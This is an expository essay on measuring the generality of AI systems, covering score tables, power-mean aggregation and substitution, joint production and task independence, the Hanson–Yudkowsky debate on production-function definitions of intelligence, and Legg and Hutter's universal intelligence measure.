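# Measuring the generality of AI systems: production functions, task independence and substitutability

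## Tasks, production functions and independence

The generality of an AI system is how widely and evenly its performance extends across different tasks. A chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else. A chatbot can write letters, fix code and answer questions about tax, though it does some of these tasks badly. Most people would call the chatbot more general, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure how much more general it is.

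The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). While the Act was still a draft, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) pointed out that someone would have to define what makes two tasks distinct, and that the proposed wording might cover methods as simple as linear regression (fitting a straight line to data). One of the proposals it compared set a minimum number of tasks, for example ten.

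Tasks are hard to count because the count depends on how one divides up the work. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) observes that a system looks very general if its use is described as "social media", though by that standard a routine for encrypting data looks even more general. The same system looks narrow if its use is described as "next-token prediction". Defining generality by revenue doesn't help much, since it would rank BlackRock's trading system Aladdin above the language models. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a theory of tasks. AI researchers pick their tasks case by case and have no general account of how one task relates to another, whereas an aircraft engineer knows how a change in wind speed affects a landing and can test for it. For measurement purposes, a task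 is a piece of work whose result someone can score, and the measurer has to defend the choice of tasks.

### Level and breadth

Nearly every measure of generality is based on a table with a row for each system, a column for each task and a score in each cell. Here is a small example with invented scores out of 100.

| | Translation | Coding | Tax advice | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
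| System B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

A performs better on three tasks, and B is more even. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, measures performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The paper's "Competent" grade of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most cognitive work) requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. As of September 2023, the paper placed the leading chatbots one grade lower because they reached the median on only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding.

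Under this definition, a system's breadth depends on the target score. With a target of 60 points, B covers four tasks and A covers three. With a target of 80, A still covers three but B covers none. The word "most" also matters, because A meets a requirement for high scores on most tasks, with no penalty for its score of 10.

Morris and colleagues also allow only two values of breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees. They propose six grades, from no ability at any task (G.0) through mastery of one task (G.1), a closely related set of tasks (G.2) and tasks in several different domains (G.3), up to the whole of human cognitive work (G.5). The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes. Morris and colleagues' scheme is based on the minimum level of performance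 across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not quantify "mastery".

Measuring how much each row varies, instead of setting a bar, can mislead, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) show in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They compare two agents with the same mean score on six tasks, 0.625 out of 1. The first has a variance of 0.016 and looks far more general than the second, which has a variance of 0.203 and fails two tasks outright. But each task consists of four smaller items, and when they regroup the 24 items by subject, the first agent has failed every item in one subject area. Its low variance came from how the items had been grouped into tasks. Using variance this way also requires that 0.75 on one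 task mean the same as 0.75 on another, which is almost never so, and that the tasks be about equally hard. Their own measure is therefore based on difficulty.

The scores in individual cells also hide some unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of erratic performance, starts from the observation that small changes in phrasing or format can turn a system's right answer into a wrong one. It also cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants on some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. A score of 65 on coding may mean that a system is moderately good at all requests, or that it handles about two thirds of them perfectly and fails the rest. Some columns are also missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels of Morris and colleagues, argues that existing efforts do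 not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

### Helping with many tasks, finishing one alone

A score table can also conflate two different achievements. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines horizontal generality as the ability to contribute to many different tasks, and vertical generality as the ability to complete tasks efficiently with minimal outside help. Calculators and search engines have a lot of horizontal generality, while animals and plants have vertical generality.

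When a reader asked for a more precise definition, the author imagined a long list of tasks that begins with inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and forming a cat that catches mice and raises kittens. Horizontal generality is the number of tasks on the list to which a thing can contribute. On these three tasks, a cat scores 1, a calculator 2 and a superintelligence 3. Vertical generality is the fraction of a single task's necessary cognitive subtasks that the thing can perform. The calculator therefore has more horizontal generality than the cat, even though it could never finish either of its two tasks alone and the cat needs almost no help with its one.

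The author distinguishes this from breadth and depth of knowledge, which describe what a system draws on rather than what it accomplishes. Software development requires both programming skill and an understanding of what users want, so a system with deep knowledge of programming could still get stuck halfway through a project.

The discussion under the post exposed a weakness in the vertical count. One reader suggested that an AI able to do everything in OpenAI's research group would be vertically general but not horizontally general, since it might be unable to drive a car. The author doubted that it would be even vertically general, because people would still have to supply its electricity and maintain its hardware, and those are subtasks too. But a cat also depends on air and prey that it doesn't produce. The fraction therefore depends on where someone draws the line between the task and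 the surroundings that the system may take for granted.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate autonomy scale, which grades how far an agent can act without human direction, offers a rough parallel. They give Waymo's self-driving car A.4 for autonomy and G.2 for generality because it handles all the driving tasks and nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 and G.3 because it covers more domains, but a person starts each task and checks the result. The parallel is only rough because human oversight is different from the share of subtasks a system does. Still, both pairs of scales make a distinction that matters when interpreting test results. A test made up of well-defined questions with graded answers measures something close to contribution, because somebody else chose the questions and will have to use the answers.

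### Production functions

Scores say nothing about what went into them. Thórisson and colleagues insist that every action takes time and energy, and that leaving these out of a model of a task amounts to assuming an infinite supply. Economists have a standard tool for the problem, the production function, which is a rule that gives the output from whatever goes into making it. For an AI system at task i one can write

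y_i = f_i(x, s)

where y_i is the output on the task, x stands for the inputs (resources that the work uses up, such as compute, data or time) and s for the features of the system, such as its architecture, training method or tools. The function has a subscript because the same inputs and features yield different amounts at different tasks. Robin Hanson proposed in 2008 to treat intelligence itself in these terms.

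In an invented example, a system produces y = s√c usable contract summaries a day, where c is its compute in some unit and s measures how well its design suits the work. With c = 100 and s = 2, it produces 20. The partial derivative of y with respect to c, written ∂y/∂c, is the rate at which output grows when compute rises slightly and everything else stays the same. Here it equals s/(2√c), or 0.1, so one more unit of compute adds about a tenth of a summary a day. With a better design, s = 4, the same extra unit adds about two tenths. A feature can therefore raise output directly and also change how much output an extra unit of an input adds. Some features, such as a web browser, are either present or absent, so the analyst compares output with and without them.

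Each cell of a score table is one point on a curve of score against budget. If A scores 90 in coding and B scores 65, A may be the better system or may have had a bigger budget, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which.

The literature uses the term "production function" at two levels, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. At the level of the system, compute and data go in and a result on a task comes out: a summary, a working program. At the level of the economy, the results on tasks are what goes in, and the output is something like national income:

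Y = F(y_1, y_2, …, y_n)

Each y_i is the output of f_i and an input to F. Evidence about f_i, such as how many points a coding score gains when compute doubles, carries no information about F, which describes how much more an economy produces when coding becomes cheap and plumbing does not. Economists who model automation usually give F a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which also describes the ways of averaging a row of scores.

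### Averages and substitution

Turning a row into one number means deciding how far strength on one task makes up for weakness on another. The power mean has a dial for exactly this:

G = (Σ w_i a_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a_i is the score on task i, w_i is the weight of that task (the weights add up to 1), and the exponent ρ determines which kind of mean the formula gives. At ρ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, and at ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest task score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this family of means to the scores of AI systems and calls ρ the compensability exponent.

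Economists usually express the same parameter as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage change in the ratio of two outputs when the rate at which one can replace the other, with the total held constant, changes by one percent. The replacement rate itself is easier to picture. With equal weights, a small gain on a weak task is worth (strong score ÷ weak score)^(1−ρ) times the same gain on a strong one. System A scores 90 on its strong tasks and 10 on route planning, a ratio of 9, so a small gain in route planning is worth 9^(1−ρ) times the same gain on a strong task, and this value depends on which average is used.

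| Average | ρ | σ | System A | System B | Worth of a point on A's weak task, in points on a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | infinite | 70 | 65 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | about 52 | 65 | 9 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 30 | 65 | 81 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 10 | 65 | no number of points is enough |

System B scores 65 whatever the exponent, because it scores 65 on every task. A wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other three. The two systems tie at a ρ of about 0.65, or a σ a little under 3, and A loses at any lower value. A therefore loses even under some averages that let strong scores offset weak ones to a considerable degree.

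The right exponent depends on how someone uses the system and can't be worked out from the scores alone, so two competent people can disagree about the same row. If the four tasks are separate jobs for separate customers, A does more good work, and the arithmetic mean reflects that fairly. If they are stages of one delivery, A's failure at planning the route may spoil the rest. If the user can pass the route planning to a colleague, the only cost of A's score of 10 is what the colleague charges.

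The extreme settings have practical faults as well. Fourati notes that the minimum changes only when the weakest score changes, so a developer could improve every other ability without changing the result. A single zero also makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, and Fourati has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number for the formula to work.

The choice of tasks can affect the ranking as much as the exponent does. If route planning is split into planning by road and planning by rail, and each system scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole, A's arithmetic mean falls from 70 to 58 and B takes the lead, though neither system has changed. Weights could correct for this if anyone knew the right ones. Changing the units can also change the ranking. If route planning is marked out of 1,000 while the other tasks stay out of 100, A averages 92.5 and B averages 211. The geometric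 mean would at least keep the two systems in the same order after such a change of units, because the change multiplies both of their results by the same factor.

### Four claims under one word

Fourati writes that adding up scores treats abilities as "independent and somehow compensatory". Writers on AI and tasks use "independent" for at least four different claims, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

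Sometimes the claim that two tasks are independent is statistical, meaning that scores on them are uncorrelated across systems. Chess and Polish translation would be independent in this sense if a system's chess rating didn't help predict how well it translates Polish. Human test scores, however, are correlated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recount how the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on some cognitive tests usually did well on the others, the pattern behind the idea of a general factor. They add that such a factor describes a population and does not measure how general any one member of it is. Adding different systems to the sample can change a correlation even if the systems already in it stay the same.

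Economists more often have costs in mind. Production is non-joint when making one output costs the same whatever else the producer makes, so that total cost is a sum of separate costs:

C(y_1, …, y_n) = C_1(y_1) + … + C_n(y_n)

*Non-Separable Joint Cost Functions and Returns to Scope* (Scholz, 2026) gives an intuitive test of independence: a firm's products are independent if one could split the firm into a separate firm for each product without affecting production. A bakery and a garage that share only an owner would pass this test. If splitting the firm would raise the total cost, economists say there are economies of scope.

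Real firms often fail the test. Ding (2022), in *Industry Linkages from Joint Production*, studied how changes in foreign demand for one of a firm's products affected its others, using data on American manufacturers across 206 industries. When demand for one product rose, sales in the firm's other industries rose too, whereas non-joint production would have left them unchanged. The increase was larger where the industries shared knowledge inputs such as research, software and management. Ding gives the example of General Electric, where scientists hired to improve jet turbines may have ideas that also improve the company's MRI scanners. Ideas are partly non-rival, meaning that using one in one place leaves most of it available elsewhere. Real estate is more rival, so a firm that makes more glass in a building it cannot enlarge has to make less of something else there. On average, a 10 percent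 rise in output in other industries lowered prices in a given industry by 0.4 percent.

These are factories, and the size of the effect need not carry over to AI, but the mechanism plausibly does. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes general-purpose models as relying on one internal representation for a wide range of tasks, including some they were not trained for. That representation is a shared input. Suppose a training run costs 100 and adapting the model costs 10 per task. Two tasks then cost 120 if they share a training run and 220 if each has its own.

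The usual test for joint production, based on a theorem Robert Hall published in 1973, checks whether producing more of one output changes the marginal cost of another. In the example just given it doesn't, because the shared cost is fixed, so the test would miss the saving. Scholz remarks that the literature on production functions has largely assumed away fixed costs. The test can also indicate joint production where there is none. When some input is fixed in the short run, expanding one product takes that input away from the others, and costs look joint even if the products share no technique. For example, two teams training unrelated models on the same full cluster of chips would look like joint producers only because they compete for the chips. Scholz derives a corrected test for this case, C_ij × C_KK = C_iK × C_jK, where the subscripts mark second derivatives of cost with respect to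 outputs i and j and the fixed input K.

Correlated scores on two tasks don't show whether building systems for both saves money. If ten laboratories each build one program for chess and a separate one for translation, the richer laboratories will probably have better programs of both kinds. The scores will then correlate, even though no laboratory saves money by making both.

A further claim is that the value of one output does not depend on the others. A correct translation of a contract is worth the same whether or not the system can also plan a route, but a correct diagnosis of a leaking pipe is worth little to someone who can't get the pipe mended. Using the arithmetic mean assumes this kind of independence, because each point on a task adds the same amount whatever the other scores are. It requires no assumption about correlation. Fourati conflates correlation with dependence in value,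 taking the positive correlations in human test results as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, and so as a reason against letting strengths compensate for weaknesses. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but this correlation doesn't show whether long arms make up for short legs in a swimmer. Fourati's other evidence, that a poor working memory constrains reasoning, is more relevant because it concerns how a weakness affects the rest of the same mind.

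Finally, independence can mean that failing at one step of a task does not change the chance of failing at another. If a system gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, it completes the whole task about 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If all its failures come from misreading the instructions at the start, the steps succeed or fail together, and it completes the task 90 percent of the time. Thórisson and colleagues use the multiplying rule to estimate the difficulty of a compound task. They take the ratio of successful action sequences to all possible sequences, which is the chance that a performer acting at random would succeed, and multiply these ratios for tasks done one after another. The rule holds as long as the state in which one part ends does not affect the chance of success in the next. It gives wrong estimates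 when a system can notice and repair its own mistakes, and errs in the opposite direction when an unnoticed early mistake corrupts everything after it.

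## Hanson's proposal to measure intelligence by a production function

In October 2008, the economist Robin Hanson proposed in a blog comment that intelligence be described with a production function. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, had just defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Hanson thought this definition dealt badly with resources and that economists had a better tool. They argued about it in posts and comments over the following days. Neither produced a measure that anyone could apply, but between them they found many of the difficulties in measuring generality.

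Hanson had long questioned the special status of intelligence. In a 1996 email discussion, Dan Clemmensen argued that computers would change economic growth more deeply than cars or radio had, because computers augment intelligence. Hanson (1996) asked what made augmenting intelligence so different from augmenting communication, transport or lifespan.

### Bits divided by resources

For Yudkowsky, an intelligent system is one that steers the future towards outcomes it prefers. To measure how strongly it steers, he asked how rare such good outcomes are among all the possible ones:

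bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a delivery van could take any of 1,024 routes. A program that finds the best route achieves 10 bits of optimization, and a program that finds one of the best four achieves 8. The formula uses only the order in which a system ranks outcomes, so it can compare systems with different goals.

The other two words in the definition exclude systems that Yudkowsky didn't want to call intelligent. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, optimizes powerfully, but only in one domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it needs millions of real experiments to do so. Yudkowsky guesses in *Economic Definition of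 Intelligence?* (2008) that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would far outdo biology. He therefore divided the bits by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but Yudkowsky thought this counted resources in a system's favor when they should count against it.

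Even before the division, the number of bits can be a poor measure of a task's difficulty. A reader called Toby compared two tasks in which a system has to output ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when opened as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Doubling the length of the uniform string would add ten million bits to the score but barely make the task harder.

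Yudkowsky answered that the uniform string looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. For a mind that tried strings at random, with a tester that answered only pass or fail, it would be the harder of the two. One reader objected that hiding the rule in this way changes the problem, and that a tester who gave partial credit would make the uniform string easy again. Toby's example is a serious objection to measuring in bits, because the number of bits measures how rare good solutions are, which is a poor guide to how much skill it takes to find them. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, writing that some spaces are easier to search than others and that he would look instead at how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. Another reader pointed out that real solutions aren't discrete, so nobody can count them without first choosing how to measure the space.

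### The whole curve instead of one ratio

In a comment, Hanson proposed writing a production function for each task, covering both the system's inputs and its features, and then studying the partial derivatives. He expected abstraction to be the hard part, because someone has to group diverse tasks into a few kinds, do the same for inputs and features, and decide which of them count as the system's intelligence.

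Hanson's example of a feature that people have studied in this way was human IQ. Researchers have looked at how people's output varies with IQ and with the task, both when their other resources stay within an ordinary range and when those resources vary a lot. He said that even this was hard and that he had no idea how to extend it to arbitrary systems. Yudkowsky criticized the example by comparing an IQ test to a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon, which would have been little use to the Wright brothers. He also asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, since data on what employers pay for IQ cover only differences among humans.

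Yudkowsky conceded the point about dividing optimization by resources. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he thought the second was probably much better designed. Random guessing needs about 2^40 guesses, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be doing about as well as chance. With the second mind's two trillion operations, random guessing would reach only about 41 bits, and it would need about 10^24 guesses to reach 80.

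However, Yudkowsky reasonably asked why a partial derivative should be less naive, since it also divides output by resources, only in small amounts. The contract summarizer, with output y = 2√c, produces 0.2 summaries per unit of compute at 100 units and 0.1 at 400. Dividing output by resources would therefore rate the same system as half as intelligent when it runs on four times the compute. But the derivative also halves, from 0.1 to 0.05, so a single derivative is no better than a single ratio as a measure of intelligence. The advantage of Hanson's proposal is that it keeps the whole curve. The 2 in front of the square root, which describes the design, stays the same at every budget, provided the analyst has the right curve.

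Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering of intelligences, based on better performance with the same resources, in which some pairs have no ranking. System A ranks above system B if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. Suppose that with c units of compute, A produces 2√c summaries and B produces 0.1c. A does better below 400 units and B does better above, so neither ranks above the other. One reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* wanted to treat how well a mind uses additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence. He wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work any better or be overwhelmed.

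This complicates measuring generality, because each task added to the comparison is another chance for two curves to cross. The broader the range of tasks, the fewer pairs of systems one can rank without further assumptions.

### Who decides what the output is worth

Yudkowsky's main worry about production functions was how to measure output. Economists mostly deal with fungible goods, such as grain, where one tonne is as good as another. Most products of thought are not fungible. Two copies of a file, for example, are worth about as much as one. Yudkowsky asked, if a writer draws on a thousand separate memories to produce an essay, how much has the writer used and how well have they done?

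Economists can use market prices to put grain and drug designs on one scale. But those prices depend on someone's judgement of value, so a society whose hedge funds judge badly ends up with inaccurate prices. An AI that has to judge what its own resources are worth has the same task as the hedge funds. Prices also can't measure how smart a whole economy is, because they result from judgements made within that economy.

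Yudkowsky also wanted to recognize intelligence by observation, without assuming what a system wants. Suppose a program prefers two units of processor time to one unit of memory. Memory may be worth less than twice as much as processor time for its purposes, or the program may use memory badly. An observer who doesn't know the program's goals can't tell which. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that an efficient AI would divide each resource among its tasks so that shifting a little from one task to another would not change its expected utility. Expected utility would then be a common measure of what each resource is worth to the AI. But to use it to measure the program's intelligence, the observer must first assume that the program is efficient, which is what the observer was trying to measure.

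Creative solutions raise a different problem, because a clever system may reach its goal by skipping tasks on the economist's diagram. For example, if Kasparov had been free to use any means against Deep Blue, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Yudkowsky imagined an AI or an economy that abolished money, which would leave the accounts without a unit of measurement.

Most of these objections no longer apply when a tester sets the task and marks the result. The tester supplies the goal and decides what a good answer is worth, so the measure doesn't require market prices or guesses about what the system wants. Nearly all AI testing works this way, and Hanson's function is well defined for each such test. The objection about creativity still applies, because a system that gets a good result by a route the tester never considered will get either no credit, or full credit for something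 the tester didn't mean to measure. And the scores measure only how well the system pursues goals that people assign to it.

Yudkowsky's alternative has a worse practical problem. He admits that nobody can compute optimization power exactly on any real-world problem, though there are methods for estimating it roughly. He gave up operational testing to get a definition that accounts for creative shortcuts and doesn't presume a fixed goal. An engineer choosing between two systems would find Hanson's curves more useful.

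The discussion also produced a useful way to tell inputs from features. One reader defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but is no longer available for the others once it has been used up on one. By this test, an hour of compute is an input, while knowledge of French grammar is a feature, because a system can use it to translate one letter and still have all of it for the next. The reader concluded that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, where saving a resource leaves more for something else.

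### From a common cause to a common index

As Yudkowsky read him, Hanson then asked in return what use economists would have for a general concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Intelligence in Economics* that someone has to choose one of a vast number of possible arrangements of steel to get a working car, and that an economist who leaves out this choice can't explain where car designs come from.

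Designing cars and trading for a hedge fund take different skills, and a good car designer may be a bad trader. Yudkowsky answered by tracing the skills back to a common cause. They come from different schools, which grew out of different academic lineages, but all those lineages came from human brains, which are built by mostly the same genes and run much the same learning algorithms. Adults differ more than infants do because they have learned different things. A later reader of the post added that economists tend to assume anyone can get the expertise to build a standard car at about the same price, although most firms that try to enter the expensive end of the market fail.

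The argument is a convincing account of where skills come from, but it doesn't supply a measure of intelligence. A cause that all people share can't explain why one person outperforms another, and a brain design that makes many skills possible may still have parts that matter more for some skills than for others. A single number for intelligence requires that the parts can be combined in the same way for every task.

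Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote that requirement down, so the formalization here is not theirs. It uses a condition that economists call separability. Let a system have two features, speed s and knowledge k, and let f_i(x, s, k) be its output on task i from inputs x. A single index h can replace the two features without loss if one can write, for every task,

f_i(x, s, k) = g_i(x, h(s, k))

The function g_i may change from task to task, but h has to stay the same. When both features help and the functions are smooth, this amounts to a condition on the trade-off between them:

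(∂f_i/∂s) ÷ (∂f_i/∂k) is the same for every task and does not depend on x

The ratio is the amount of extra knowledge that makes up for losing a small unit of speed. If it differs between tasks, no index can work for all of them.

Suppose the outputs on three tasks are sk, s²k² and sk³. The ratio is k/s on the first task and 2sk² ÷ 2s²k, which is also k/s, on the second. These two tasks therefore share the index h = sk, even though output grows faster on the second. On the third task the ratio is k³ ÷ 3sk², or k/(3s). A unit of speed replaces only a third as much knowledge there, so h does not work as an index for that task. The table applies this to three invented systems.

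| System | Speed s | Knowledge k | Output sk | Output s²k² | Output sk³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 9 |

P and Q have the same index and the same output on the first two tasks, but Q produces four times as much on the third. R has the highest index but produces the least on the third task. Someone who tested only the first two tasks would find perfect agreement between those tasks and might buy R for the third.

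Even where an index exists, it only ranks systems. If h = sk works, so does its square or its logarithm, with g_i adjusted to match. Saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale. This is another difficulty for dividing by resources, because ratios depend on the scale.

A user's compute budget can also affect whether an index of speed and knowledge ranks systems correctly. Suppose that on some task extra compute c substitutes for speed s, so that output is k(s + c), where k is knowledge. The ratio of the marginal product of speed to that of knowledge is then k/(s + c), which shrinks as compute grows. Speed therefore matters much less to a user with a lot of compute than to one with little, and an index that ranks systems correctly for one may rank them wrongly for the other.

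By the same condition, two tasks belong in the same group if they have the same trade-off between features. In the example, the first two tasks form one group and the third forms another, and a measurer could report an index for each group. With only two features, two numbers are always enough, because the measurer can simply report speed and knowledge. But real systems have many features, and nobody has a complete list of them.

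An index can seem to exist when it doesn't. If speed and knowledge happened to be equal in every system built so far, the outputs would be s², s⁴ and s⁴, and all three tasks would rank the systems in the same order. A single number would predict the scores well until somebody built a fast system that knew very little.

Separability does not settle Hanson's question of which features count as "intelligence", because it could hold for an index that mixes knowledge with the speed of the internet connection. Whether to call that index intelligence is a choice of terminology, and different people may need different answers. A buyer may want the connection included, while a researcher comparing training methods probably would not.

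### One improvement or thousands

Hanson first wrote about the difficulty of defining one index. In later writings he claimed that ability itself consists of a great many parts, which people improve separately. In 2011 he compared a comprehensive theory of intelligence to a comprehensive theory of "betterness". He thought such a theory might exist but was unlikely to add much power. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because nothing connects a better cup of tea with a better car, whereas one set of mechanisms might support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, so that improving those mechanisms would improve all of it.

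Hanson developed the argument further in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI. He now described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He argued that doing well over a wide range of tasks probably takes thousands of good modules, each with a particular job, and that a much better system would need much better versions of a large share of them. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen one reasonable choice of overall architecture make a huge difference over another. As an analogy, he imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging "an industry".

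Hanson was arguing against the idea that a single project could improve its AI so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. His claim also matters for measurement. One can picture a table of derivatives with a row for each task and a column for each feature, where each cell gives the gain in output on that task from a small improvement in that feature. If Hanson is right, most columns have gains in only a few rows. If there are general mechanisms of intelligence, at least one column should have large gains in nearly every row. An average over tasks can't settle this, because one broad improvement or many narrow ones could raise it.

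A reader of the 2014 review replied that big changes often come from asking a new question about existing parts. Ignaz Semmelweis used handwashing, an old practice, to stop doctors infecting their patients, and Malcolm McLean reorganized world trade around the shipping container without inventing ships or trucks. These examples show that a small change can have large effects, but each improved just one area of work.

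Hanson and Yudkowsky published their longer debate as a book in 2013, and it includes Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper's central question is how much further cognitive work one gets back from investing cognitive work in faster hardware or better algorithms. This is closer to Hanson's derivatives than to the old division by resources, because it concerns how output changes when a feature improves. It still requires an account of output that covers many kinds of cognitive work.

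Hanson and Yudkowsky later disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program that became stronger at the board game Go than its predecessors without using any human knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that AI progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. The example is weak evidence about generality in any case, because a large improvement at one game doesn't show how many tasks an advance helps with.

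Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. In most research fields, dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, he expected a few papers to receive a larger share of its citations than in other fields, but he predicted that they would not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he made the broader claim that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. He acknowledged that the test could not distinguish lumpy fields from smooth ones if researchers cite a paper according to its rank within the field, whatever the size of its contribution. He thought this unlikely.

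A reader brought up the atomic bomb, which is a harder case for Hanson. Many small improvements each left the yield at zero, but together they produced 22 kilotons. When parts are useless without one another, output can jump even if no single innovation is large. Such a jump would be compatible with his account of innovation but would still surprise anyone tracking output.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) is about how many tasks one system should do. Eric Drexler had argued that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, such as translating, planning or testing other systems, often from separate firms. Hanson was sympathetic to this view and collected the objections to it. Rohin Shah replied that in deep learning, a system trained end to end usually beats one assembled from designed parts. He expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone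 could build it. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient, an effect economists call economies of scope.

Hanson answered with the history of firms. Marx and Engels expected a single giant firm to take over each industry, and most scholars today think they were wrong. Firms tend to make what needs close coordination with their central decisions and buy the rest. Smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a reason like this to be big. Hanson granted that machine learning systems have less visible structure than the software they replaced, but he thought it was a vast exaggeration to conclude that much larger systems would have little internal structure. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he still counted technologies that broadly improve abilities as rare.

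General-purpose models use a shared internal representation, which fits the critics' expectation better than Drexler's picture of separate services. These models are less of a problem for Hanson's claim about innovation, because a single product can still get its abilities from thousands of separate improvements in data, training and hardware. To find out which improvements help with all tasks and which help with only a few, someone would have to change them one at a time and measure the output on each task.

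## Scores averaged over all environments or all levels of difficulty

Measuring how each improvement affects each task requires a list of tasks. Several researchers have tried to avoid listing tasks by defining a space of them mathematically and averaging over it. They still have to choose something in place of the list, such as a rule for weighting the tasks or a scale of difficulty, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

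### All computable environments

The most ambitious attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and includes every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one, the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so almost any game or puzzle fits this description. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

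The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas no short program can print most irregular strings of that length. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one millionth.

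Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because an agent has to guess which environment it is in from what it has seen so far. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits these numbers gives 58. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and agents that follow it score higher under these weights.

Under this definition Deep Blue scores very low, because outside chess it can't exploit even trivial patterns. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it gains a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

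An average over all environments has to give some more weight than others. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, show that equal weights would be useless even for a finite set of all possible problems, because every search method would have the same average score. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as meaning that no single algorithm works best for every problem.

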